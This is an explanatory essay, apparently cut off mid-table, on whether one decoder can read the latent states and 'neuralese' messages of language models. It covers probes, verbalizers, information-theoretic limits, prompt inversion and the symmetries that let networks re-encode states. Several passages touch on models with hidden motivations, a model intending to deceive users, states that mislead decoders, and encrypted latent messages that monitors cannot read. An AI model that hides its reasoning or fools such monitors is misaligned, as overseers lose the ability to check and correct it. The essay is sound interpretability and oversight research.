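# Can one decoder read the latent messages of neural networks? The limits on recovering meaning from latent states

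## Latent states, latent messages and what it means to decode them

Neural networks are programs that turn an input into an output by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. A language model's input and output are text, which anyone can read, but the lists in between mean nothing to a human reader. Some recent systems pass such lists from one step of reasoning to the next, or from one model to another, without writing any text. A decoder is any procedure that turns these numbers into something more legible, such as a label, a text or a reconstruction of the input. Researchers have built many decoders for particular networks and questions. A universal decoder would work for any network, content and circumstance. Whether one can exist depends a good deal on what "work" means.

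### From tokens to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. An activation is the list at one layer and one position in the text. Among open models, Google's Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers and activations of 5,376 numbers, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers (Ma and Rui, 2026, *Where's the Plan?*). A line of twenty tokens therefore produces 1,240 activations in Gemma-3-27B, or about 6.7 million numbers. A latent state is one or more activations, taken together and considered as something that carries information.

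A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It computes a correction and adds it, a rule that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the layer's computation. The final activation is then the original embedding plus the contributions of all the layers. This running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since the stream does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. Whatever a layer adds stays there for later layers to use, unless one of them subtracts it again.

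Each position in the text has its own stream, and components called attention heads move information between streams. A head computes a list of values from the activation at each position, mixes these lists using weights it also computes, and adds the result to the stream at the destination. The activation at the end of a line can therefore hold information about a word near the beginning. After the last layer, the network converts the final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

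Even so, an activation is not easy to read. The programming blog Made of Bugs compares it to an "opaque data structure" because it contains many features but a programmer cannot look any of them up directly.

Rhyme provides a convenient test case. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and an instruction to write a couplet, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the model has just processed the line break after the first line, the word "rabbit" has not yet appeared in the text. The model's state at that point may already contain the word, or it may contain something from which the word will follow. A decoder should be able to distinguish between these two cases.

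### Where latent messages arise

A latent message is a latent state that passes to a later step of the same network, or to another network, without becoming text. By this definition, every transformer sends latent messages. Layer 30, for example, passes its activation to layer 31. The network's key-value cache also stores what its attention heads computed at earlier positions. The keys determine how strongly a head weights each position, and the values are what it copies from there. The state at the line break therefore remains available while the model produces the second line of the couplet.

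Some designs lengthen this unwritten stretch of computation. In a network with recurrent depth, some layers run repeatedly before any text comes out, with each loop's output becoming the next loop's input. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that this design is attractive because a smaller and cheaper model can do more in a single step and has less need to write out intermediate steps.

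Latent messages can also replace the notes a model writes while reasoning. An ordinary model reduces its final activation to one token before it starts the next step, which loses most of the information in the activation. *Reflections on Neuralese*, an online essay, describes an experiment in which researchers removed that reduction from GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model. Instead, they fed the final activation straight back in as the next embedding. After training, the model reached roughly the same performance with between a third and a tenth of the reasoning steps.

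Latent messages can also pass between agents, which are separate copies of a model, or different models, working on a task together. When agents exchange text, the receiver starts again from the embeddings. *KVMARK* (2026) points out that this loses everything in the sender's internal state. A sender can instead transmit its key-value cache, and *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes the receiver as then continuing as if it had processed the sender's text itself. Other methods send less. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) lists systems that transmit a weighted average of token embeddings, a single activation or a sequence of last-layer activations, and proposes one that sends the cache of a single layer.

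Models send caches instead of text because writing text and reading it again takes time and loses information. But the receiver can use a cache directly only if it shares the sender's architecture. When the architectures differ, *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026), like the earlier work it builds on, trains an adapter to translate the sender's cache into the receiver's format.

### Written and private reasoning

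A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Models write it because one pass through the layers allows only limited computation, and the next pass can build on a written intermediate result. People can also inspect it. Hashim notes that OpenAI caught misbehaviour in a model during training by monitoring its chain of thought, although the written reasoning is an incomplete record of the model's internal computation.

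A private chain of thought is multi-step reasoning that a network carries out in latent states and never writes as text. Neuralese is the informal name for the code of latent messages, especially when a model feeds them back to itself in place of text. The difference between a private chain of thought and ordinary computation is one of degree, because every model computes something between one written token and the next. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between explicit planning, where the plan is part of the model's output, and implicit planning, where it is part of the hidden activations. A model that writes "possible rhymes: rabbit, habit" before a couplet plans explicitly. If "rabbit" is present only in the state at the line break, the plan is implicit. One stored rhyme is still far from a private chain of thought, in which each hidden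 step builds on the one before.

The question became pressing in September 2026, when the news outlet *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. In December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words.

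### Four senses of recovering meaning

People who say that a decoder recovers the meaning of a state may mean that it rebuilds the input, predicts the network's behaviour, identifies a property the state carries, or identifies what the network uses the state for. A decoder can do one of these and fail at the others.

Rebuilding the input means recovering the text that produced the state. For the couplet, a perfect result would be the line about the carrot, word for word. That would prove that the state preserves the line, but it would leave out the rabbit, which is the interesting part. *Reflections on Neuralese* gives a more worrying example. A model that intends to write secure code faithfully and a model that intends to deceive the user could both have received the same request for secure code, and a decoder that returns the request gives the same output for both. A given network without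 random sampling always computes the same state from the same prompt, so the two intentions would have to belong to two differently trained networks, or follow from some difference earlier in the run. A reader still cannot tell from the rebuilt prompt which of the two networks produced the state.

Predicting behaviour means using the state to say what the network will do next, here that the second line will end in "rabbit", or will do so with a certain probability. It is the easiest of the four to score and to overrate. Anyone with a copy of the network can run it from the stored state and predict its behaviour very well without understanding it. A person who sees only the words "carrot" and "grab it" may well guess "rabbit" too. A decoder should therefore be judged by how much it improves on guesses made from the text alone.

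A more modest goal is to name a property of a state, for example that the state at the line break carries the sound of the coming rhyme or the topic of animals. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from activations. Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word the model would use to finish the rhyme. In the largest Gemma, Llama and Qwen models (Qwen is Alibaba's family of open models), the probes did far better at the line break than at the positions just after it. The state at the line break therefore contained information about the rhyme, but this does not show that the network uses it. An attention head might copy the sound of the rhyme word to the line break without any later computation depending on it.

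An experimenter has to change a state to find out what the network uses it for. Ma and Rui ran each model on two versions of a line with different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear", and transplanted the activation at the line break from one run into the other. In Gemma-3-27B, the transplant at the most effective layer switched the ending to the other rhyme in 63% of samples. It had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including Llama-3.1-70B, even though probes had succeeded in the larger ones. In those other models, a transplant at the last word of the line redirected the rhyme. The line-break state therefore carries the rhyme in all three of the largest models, but only Gemma-3-27B relies on it. The 63% figure comes from five pairs of lines and has an interval from 48% to 78%, but that uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference between the models.

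A full account of use would also cover the words before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues computed the average difference between activations for lines with two different rhymes, scaled it up somewhat, and added it at a single position near the end of the first line. They chose the position and layer that worked best for each model, and steered rhymes in 23 open models. The words before the rhyme changed too. A Gemma model that had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing" wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" after the intervention. Interventions also have a weakness, as Ma and Rui acknowledge, because a network may respond to an inserted activation without relying on the corresponding one in ordinary operation.

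The couplet about the carrot shows that a single description can succeed in one sense of decoding and fail in another. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied a verbalizer, a language model that describes activations in words, to Claude Opus 4.6 at the line break. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, but it also quoted a sentence about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. It was a poor reconstruction of the input but a correct report of the coming rhyme. The researchers then changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's state. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time, which is decent evidence that the description captured something the model uses, but also suggests that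 it did not capture all of it.

### Three senses of universal

Taken literally, a universal decoder would work on any network, and the first obstacle is format. A probe for Gemma-3-27B takes 5,376 numbers as input, so it cannot accept an activation from Llama-3.1-70B. Resizing the activation would not be enough, because the two models rely on different positions for the same rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their verbalizer from a copy of the model whose activations it describes and trained it on one layer, but they applied the same recipe to three Claude models and several open ones. A recipe for making a new decoder for each network is less general than one decoder for all of them, but it is much more plausible.

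A decoder that handled any content would have to report whatever a state holds, including things its builders never thought to ask about. A probe cannot, because it chooses from a list of answers that the experimenter fixed in advance. Given a state from the middle of a chess problem, the rhyme probe would still return a word. Success on one kind of content is also weak evidence of success on another. The rhyme word came on average eight tokens after the line break, but probes that Ma and Rui trained on general text to predict the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. There may have been nothing to find, since most prose does not require choosing a word that far in advance. Verbalizers have no fixed list of answers, but they must answer in words. *Reflections on Neuralese* suggests that some states may have no compact and faithful wording in any human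 language, since token embeddings occupy so little of the space available to activations.

Finally, the decoder must work in any circumstance, even when the inputs or the network's training differ from those its builders used to develop it. Ma and Rui used couplets written by another language model for their probes, and they warn that quirks of such data could inflate a probe's accuracy. Further training can also change a network after its decoder is finished. The hardest case is a network whose training has rewarded it, by design or by accident, for states that mislead the decoder. *Reflections on Neuralese* describes earlier work in which two artificial agents exchanged latent messages about which of two bird pictures bore a star, and a classifier learned to recover the answer from the messages. Nothing in that setup pushed the agents to fool the classifier, but a decoder meant to detect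 deception cannot assume the same of the network it reads.

### No perfect decoder, no useful decoder

Evidence that no perfect decoder exists is often weak evidence that no useful one exists. A proof that every decoder must fail on some state of some network would rule out a perfect universal decoder, but not a decoder that is right most of the time about one network, on questions someone wants answered.

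Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the verbalizer research, describes a test that bears on both claims. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation, which produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. An auditor had to find that motivation without access to the training data that caused it. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the verbalizer and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other tools for examining activations. The verbalizer is therefore far from perfect, but it raised the success rate at least fourfold.

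The value of a decoder's description depends on how it is used. An investigator can treat it as a lead, and a false lead wastes an afternoon. Anthropic's researchers work roughly this way, looking for themes rather than trusting single statements and trying to confirm their findings by independent methods. An automatic alarm that has to pick out one deceptive state among millions of harmless ones has no such follow-up check, so an error rate that an investigator would hardly notice could make it worthless.

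## Theory: how much information a latent state holds and how much can be read

A decoder can fail because it is badly built or because the state does not contain the answer. Information theory separates these two cases and sets limits that hold for every decoder. For questions about a network's own computation, however, those limits are often loose, and a state usually contains much more than anyone has managed to read from it.

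### Entropy, mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Entropy measures in bits how uncertain an unknown quantity is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice among 16 equally likely possibilities has 4 bits, since four yes-or-no questions are enough to single one out. If some possibilities are likelier than others, the entropy is lower. For a quantity $T$ that takes the value $t$ with probability $p(t)$,

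$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

The conditional entropy $H(T\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $T$ that remains, on average, for an ideal observer who has seen $Z$. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

$$I(T;Z) = H(T) - H(T\mid Z)$$

Suppose a couplet could end in any of 16 equally likely words, and knowing the state at the line break narrows these to four, still equally likely. The entropy falls from 4 bits to 2, so the state carries 2 bits of information about the rhyme.

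The data-processing inequality concerns any procedure $f$ that receives $Z$ and nothing else about the case at hand:

$$I(T;f(Z)) \le I(T;Z)$$

No decoder can add information that the state lacks, whether it is a simple probe, a verbalizer as large as the network, or a human expert with unlimited time. A decoder may bring general knowledge, for example that poems about carrots tend to feature rabbits, but $H(T)$, the uncertainty before anyone looks at the state, already takes that knowledge into account. If a description is more informative about the rhyme than the state is, the decoder must have had another source, such as a copy of the prompt. Invented details, like the white jacket in the description of the carrot couplet, make a description longer but not more informative.

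The inequality also holds inside the network. Each layer computes its states from earlier ones, so the full set of states at a later layer cannot hold more information about the prompt than the set at an earlier layer. This includes networks with recurrent depth, where the state after a thousand loops is still a function of the prompt unless something random enters along the way. By this measure, a private chain of thought never produces any information, even if it solves a chess problem. Shannon's theory does not account for how much computation a task takes, and much of the difficulty in reading latent states is computational.

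### From missing bits to unavoidable errors

Fano's inequality turns remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate. Let a decoder choose among $|\mathcal M|$ possible meanings and be wrong with probability $q$. Then

$$H(M\mid Z) \le H_2(q) + q\log_2(|\mathcal M|-1)$$

where $H_2(q)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $q$. To see why, imagine someone who has the decoder's answer and wants the true one. That person must learn whether the answer is right, which takes at most $H_2(q)$ bits on average. In the fraction $q$ of cases where it is wrong, the person must also learn which of the other meanings is correct, which takes at most $\log_2(|\mathcal M|-1)$ bits. These two pieces of information remove all the uncertainty, so together they must be at least as large as the uncertainty was.

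Take 16 possible meanings and a state that leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. Since $\log_2 15$ is about 3.91, the condition is

$$2 \le H_2(q) + 3.91\,q$$

At $q = 0.29$ the right-hand side is 0.87 + 1.13 = 2.00, and at any smaller $q$ it is less than 2. Every decoder is therefore wrong at least about 29% of the time.

The best decoder may do far worse than 71%. It reaches that accuracy only if the state makes one meaning 71% likely and the other 15 equally likely. If the state instead leaves four equally likely meanings, the uncertainty is still 2 bits, but no decoder can be right more than 25% of the time.

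### A ceiling on recovering what a speaker meant

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, applied this reasoning to language models. In their model of communication, a speaker has a meaning $M$ in mind and produces an utterance $U$ in a context $C$, which covers everything except the utterance, including the earlier conversation. A language model turns the utterance into a representation $Z$, and a decoder tries to get from $Z$ back to $M$. For a finite set of meanings, every decoder satisfies

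$$p_e \le 1 - \frac{H(M\mid U) - H_2(p_e)}{\log_2(|\mathcal M|-1)}$$

Here $p_e$ is the probability that the decoder is correct, although textbooks normally use the symbol for the probability of error. Because $p_e$ appears on both sides of the inequality, one finds the ceiling numerically, as the largest value that satisfies it.

The proof combines the two results above. Fano's inequality limits accuracy in terms of $H(M\mid Z)$, and the data-processing inequality guarantees that $H(M\mid Z)$ is at least $H(M\mid U)$, since the model computes $Z$ from $U$. The amount of text in the model's training makes no difference to the ceiling. What matters is how much uncertainty the utterance leaves, and this has two parts:

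$$H(M\mid U) = H(M\mid U,C) + I(M;C\mid U)$$

The term $H(M\mid U,C)$ is irreducible ambiguity, which remains even when the listener shares the speaker's situation. Cheng and Cotterell assume that it is usually small, because people mostly understand one another. The term $I(M;C\mid U)$ is the information about the meaning that only the context supplies. For example, Mandarin speakers can leave out the pronoun and ask "have chewing gum?" A dinner companion knows that this means "do you have chewing gum?", but the words alone leave this unclear.

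Cheng and Cotterell began their experiments with artificial languages of ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. Ten of the symbols each stood for one meaning. The other five revealed nothing about the meaning by themselves but identified it exactly in context, because the context acted as a key that shifted the symbol to the intended meaning. Small networks learned to guess the meaning from the symbol alone. Their accuracy rose as the symbols became more informative but never passed the ceiling.

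The experiments on natural language cannot refute a correct theorem, so they are useful mainly for estimating the ceiling and measuring how close existing models come to it. Cheng and Cotterell collected 904,996 Mandarin subtitles with a single pronoun, which the speaker had dropped in 20.3% of cases. On a sample of these, they trained classifiers to identify the pronoun, out of 12, from the activations of six open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. A crude rule that copies the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I" scores 85%. The ceiling was about 93%, and none of the models did much better than this rule. The ceiling may be somewhat low, because Cheng and Cotterell count only 13 forms of utterance, one for each pronoun and one for a missing pronoun, which seems to leave out hints in the rest of the sentence.

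They also extend the theorem to continuous meanings, where a guess counts as correct if it falls within some tolerance of the truth. Using data from 38,975 rounds of a game in which one player describes a colour to another, they calculated a ceiling of 70% for a tolerance of 0.2, on a scale where each of three colour coordinates runs from 0 to 1. All the models stayed below this ceiling. The extension is less secure than the original theorem because its proof lays out a grid of reference points and assumes that a guess close to the true colour always has the same nearest reference point. This is false near the border between two points. For example, with reference points at 0 and 2, a true value of 0.9 and a guess of 1.1 are close together but have different nearest points. The 70% is therefore better treated as an estimate than as a proven limit.

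The theorem can limit how well a speaker's meaning is recovered, but it gives no reason to think that a network's own computation is unreadable. A speaker's intention lies outside the text, which may not reveal it, whereas a network's intermediate result lies inside the network. If a network adding 17 and 19 has reached 36, and its state determines that result, then no uncertainty about the result remains given the state, and Fano's ceiling on decoding accuracy is 100%.

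It does apply when the meaning of a state depends on something the decoder cannot see. A latent message between two agents could work like the five keyed symbols. A receiver with the rest of the conversation in its cache could read it exactly, while a decoder that sees only the message could learn nothing from it. Giving the decoder the surrounding states as well would fix this. A high ceiling on what can be decoded also doesn't show whether the network uses what a decoder finds, a question that Cheng and Cotterell leave to future work.

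### How many bits a state holds

By bit count alone, latent messages look far richer than text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 16.6 bits. An activation of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers occupies 65,536 bits, as much as about 3,950 tokens. *Reflections on Neuralese* makes a similar comparison for GPT-2, but warns that there are many reasons not to expect the theoretical ratio in practice.

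One of those reasons is that the comparison measures the size of the container. What the container holds depends on where the numbers came from. If a known network computes a state deterministically from a prompt of 100 tokens, there are at most $100{,}000^{100}$ possible prompts, and so at most that many possible states. The state can hold no more than

$$\log_2\left(100{,}000^{100}\right) = 100 \times 16.61 \approx 1{,}661 \text{ bits}$$

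about that prompt, or 2.5% of the space available. The same limit applies to all the states in all the layers taken together, and to everything the network derives from the prompt by silent reasoning. Only something from outside, such as random noise or uncertainty about which network produced the state, can add to it.

Real prompts hold even less information, because text is predictable. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text fits into one vector in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They put a single vector in front of a frozen language model and tuned the vector until the model reproduced a chosen text. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the limit was 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose but only 792 tokens of random words. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by nearly the same amount in both cases, around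 4,870 bits for passages from books and 4,540 bits for random words. The prose needed about three bits per token, since the model could guess much of it unaided. At that rate, a 100-token prompt in plain English holds around 300 bits.

These experiments show that a vector can store a long text that the network can recover. But the researchers found the vectors by search, and nothing suggests that networks pack their own states so tightly. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the 1,568-token figure was measured with up to 1% of tokens wrong and with the correct preceding text supplied at every step. When Llama-3.1-8B had to continue from its own output instead, accuracy fell from 99.96% to 40%, because an early mistake throws off everything after it. Tarasov and colleagues still stored 1,438 tokens on average when they added tokens one at a time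 and required a perfect result.

Tarasov and colleagues then tested whether the model could use the text as well as recite it. With a packed vector in front of the prompt, the model did moderately worse on multiple-choice questions, even when it was also given the original text, and it failed almost completely at tasks that required it to write an answer. They conclude that the vector steers the model into producing the right words without representing their content in a form it can use. They also found that vectors that reconstruct the same text equally well can lie far apart and point in nearly unrelated directions. A vector can therefore reconstruct a text perfectly and still have little to do with what the text means.

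### Different prompts, different states

Packed vectors are found by search, but ordinary states also preserve the input surprisingly well. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, a transformer gives every prompt up to the maximum length a different activation at its last token. The map from prompts to these activations is therefore injective, meaning that no two inputs share an output, even though parts of a transformer discard information when considered in isolation. The theorem covers transformers that use smooth functions throughout, start from random weights and then train for any finite number of ordinary gradient steps.

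The proof treats the distance between two prompts' final activations as a function of the network's weights. Because the network's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume, much as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has zero area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the set with probability one. Gradient steps do not collapse a region of weights that has volume into a set that has none, so the result still holds after training. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the argument extends from one pair to all pairs.

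The researchers also looked for collisions directly by comparing the final activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models. They found none. They then took the ten prompts with the most similar activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision. An activation of 65,536 bits has $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. Once prompts exceed about 3,950 tokens, there are more prompts than values, so some prompts must share an activation, though these may all be gibberish that nobody will ever write. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tested activations from Llama and Qwen models on ordinary text and found no collisions at full precision or after rounding each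 number to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in the deepest layers. In the hardest cases, changing a token moved the activation less when the prompt was longer. Such prompts still have distinct activations, but a decoder needs more precision to tell them apart.

Nikolaou and colleagues used their theorem to build SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It works from left to right. Given the tokens recovered so far, it runs the network on candidates for the next token and keeps the one whose activation matches the stored activation. On 20-token prompts to GPT-2 small, it recovered every token, in 28 seconds on average. But SIPIT needs the activation at every position. With only the last activation, it could not check each token separately, and a blind search over 100-token prompts would have to cover $10^{500}$ candidates. Nikolaou and colleagues leave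 an efficient method for that case to future work.

Exact recovery also takes a well-designed search. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried a different search on GPT-2, also with activations from every position. They recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts in full, and 97.5% when they searched longer and tested more candidates. Their method can detect its own failures by running the network on the recovered text and comparing the resulting activations with the originals. A wrong token causes a jump in the difference. A decoder that reports a meaning has no equally decisive check, though reconstruction scores for verbal descriptions use a similar idea.

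Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, studied the harder case, in which the decoder sees only the last activation. They trained an adapter that feeds the activation to a second language model, which writes its guess at the text. The decoder recovered about half of the tokens in 16-token Wikipedia passages. It recovered less of the exact wording from longer passages, but still preserved the topic fairly well. If the injectivity theorem applies to these networks, the activation also contained the information needed to recover the missing tokens, but the decoder could not extract it.

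Recovering the input exactly does not recover the meaning, as the carrot couplet showed, and someone who monitors a language model normally has the prompt already. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. This is right for properties of the prompt, but it creates a problem for probes that succeed.

### Why a strong enough probe finds everything

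If a state determines the whole prompt, it also determines everything that follows from the prompt. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew this conclusion five years before the injectivity theorem, assuming that no two sentences share a representation. They considered BERT, an early language model, and a linguistic property $T$ such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. BERT computes its representations from the sentence $S$, so they cannot hold more information about $T$ than the sentence does. One can also recover the sentence from the representations, so they cannot hold less. Hence

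$$I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) = I(T;S)$$

BERT's states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the input sentence does. A researcher can know this without running an experiment. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts only about the language, not about BERT.

The same argument applies to any network that preserves its input. After a model reads a description of a chess position, a powerful enough probe could recover the position from the model's state and run a chess program on it. The probe would then report the best move with great accuracy, even if the model cannot play chess. A sufficiently powerful probe on the carrot couplet could likewise recover the line, itself compute that "rabbit" fits, and report a plan that the network never made.

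Many researchers respond by keeping their probes simple, or by using control tasks, which test how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels. Pimentel and colleagues reject this when the aim is to measure mutual information. A probe's accuracy gives only a lower limit on the information in a state, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. They argue that if mutual information is the wrong quantity, researchers should define the one they want, and they suggest ease of extraction.

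Their own experiments support the suggestion. They trained probes for parts of speech in eleven languages, on BERT's representations and on fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore the surrounding sentence. BERT's representations determine the word as well as the context, so in theory their mutual information with the parts of speech cannot be lower than fastText's. In practice, BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages, by less than 9% of the total uncertainty each time, and slightly worse in the others. For the grammatical relations between words, it did better in all eleven, by 12% at most. BERT did worse in some languages because the probes, like every real decoder, had limited data and could not learn to extract all the information present.

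### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced Shannon's unlimited observer with a reader of limited means. The reader has a set $\mathcal V$ of possible predictors, for example all linear probes, or all networks of a certain size. A predictor $f$ looks at the state $x$ and assigns a probability $f[x](y)$ to each possible answer $y$. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the average surprise of the best predictor in the set:

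$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\; \mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

Usable information is how much the state improves the reader's predictions, compared with the best the reader can do without it:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this equals mutual information. For any smaller set, it can be much lower. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which carries as much mutual information about the sender's plans as the original text because it can be decrypted with unlimited computing power. A reader without that power learns almost nothing from it. The same can be true of latent states. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that encodes something in a highly nonlinear form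 may have high total information about it but low usable information.

Decryption increases usable information because it turns a message that a reader cannot use into one that the reader can. Usable information therefore does not obey the data-processing inequality, which resolves the puzzle about private reasoning. Suppose that a state contains two independent numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the question is whether they agree. The state determines the answer, so it holds 1 bit of mutual information with it. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the two numbers and does no better than chance, so its usable information is zero. If the next layer multiplies the numbers, the product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they do not, and a linear probe is now always right. The layer has added no Shannon information, but it has made the answer readable to the probe. A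 network that solves a chess problem in its latent states does the same on a larger scale.

Usable information also addresses the problem of the all-powerful probe. If simple probes can read the best move from a late layer but not from an early one, the network probably did some of the computation in between. The amount of information in a state then depends on the reader as well as the state. Linear probes measure what a simple monitor could extract, while a copy of the network's remaining layers measures what the network itself could. A report that a state "contains" a plan is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which readers can find the plan.

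Encryption limits a universal decoder more strictly than any count of bits does. An engineer could build a network that encrypts its latent messages, and under the standard assumptions of cryptography, no decoder with realistic computing power could read them without the key. So no single practical decoder can work for every conceivable network. This is weaker evidence about the networks that people train, because each layer must use the output of earlier layers and can do only limited computation. Whatever a network uses in its next step must therefore already be in a form that some fairly simple computation can use.

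Finding that reader is a separate problem. Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate usable information reliably from a sample, and that richer sets of predictors generally need larger samples. But the sample must pair states with correct answers. Linguists can supply these for parts of speech, but an experimenter studying a private chain of thought may not know the right answers, or even which questions to ask.

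## Theory: why a latent code does not fix its own meaning

A few lines of arithmetic can prove that two networks can behave identically on every input and still use opposite codes inside. The numbers in a state therefore do not determine what the state means, so a decoder needs examples with known answers to interpret them at all, not just to interpret them more accurately.

### Same behaviour, opposite codes

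Consider a tiny network that answers whether a word names an animal. Its input $x$ is the pair (1, 0) for "rabbit" and (0, 1) for "carrot". A first matrix turns the input into a hidden state $h = W_1x$, and a second turns the state into an output $y = Wh$. A positive output means "yes" and a negative one means "no". Let

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

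For "rabbit", the state is (1, 0) and the output is 1. For "carrot", the state is (0, 1) and the output is −1. Someone who studies this network can build a perfect decoder that maps (1, 0) to "yes" and (0, 1) to "no".

Now take the matrix that swaps the two numbers in a pair:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Build a second network by replacing $W_1$ with $AW_1$ and $W$ with $WA^{-1}$. Its hidden state is $Ah$, and its output is

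$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) = Wh$$

Swapping twice restores the original order, so $A^{-1}=A$ and the new output weights are (−1, 1). Swapping the weights cancels the swap in the state, so both networks give the same output for every input. For "rabbit", the second network has the state (0, 1) and again outputs 1, but the old decoder incorrectly decodes this state as "no". It also gets "carrot" wrong, so it is always wrong about the second network even though it was always right about the first.

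The argument works for states of any length and for any invertible matrix $A$. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the general form for two linear layers, including the constants that networks add to each layer.

Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two networks runs, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The state then carries 1 bit of information about the answer for a decoder that knows which network ran. A decoder that doesn't know gets no information from the state, so it will be wrong half the time, however large it is. The identity of the network plays the same role as the context in Cheng and Cotterell's artificial languages, where five symbols meant nothing without it.

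The argument does not apply to a decoder that can inspect the network, because the output weights (−1, 1) show that the second number pushes the answer towards "yes". Training a decoder on the new network also works, and in this example a single labelled state is enough. In general, if the states have $n$ numbers, then $n$ linearly independent states from one network, each matched with its counterpart in the other, determine $A$. The proof therefore rules out a universal decoder only in the sense of a fixed function from numbers to meanings. It allows a method that trains a new decoder for each network, or a single decoder that takes the network's weights as a second input.

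### Which re-encodings real transformers allow

Real networks apply nonlinear functions between their matrices, and $A$ can cancel on the other side only if it passes through these functions unchanged. This greatly restricts the choice of $A$. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, $A$ can multiply each number by a positive constant. With tanh, which squeezes each number between −1 and 1, $A$ can flip the sign of any number. Any function that treats all the numbers alike also allows reordering, so the swap of "yes" and "no" still works with both ReLU and tanh. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes that an arbitrary invertible matrix is not an exact symmetry of a whole transformer. Several large families of re-encodings are exact, however.

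The most important one concerns the residual stream. Many models normalise the stream before each layer reads it, using an operation called RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its overall size. Rotating a list of numbers does not change its size, so for any rotation or reflection $G$,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Gh) = G\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)$$

Every matrix that writes to the stream can then apply $G$, and every matrix that reads from it can undo $G$. *ARO* (2026) points out that all these matrices have to change together. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each number by a learned constant. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) describes how to move these constants into the next matrix, and how to convert LayerNorm, an older operation that subtracts the average first, into the same form. For a stream of 8,192 numbers, the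 size of Llama-3.1-70B's, a rotation has about 33.6 million independent angles. Each setting of these angles gives a network with the same behaviour but different activations.

Li and Shen list other exact re-encodings inside the layers:

| Part of the transformer | Changes that leave behaviour the same |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | Any rotation or reflection, and any overall rescaling, across all layers at once |
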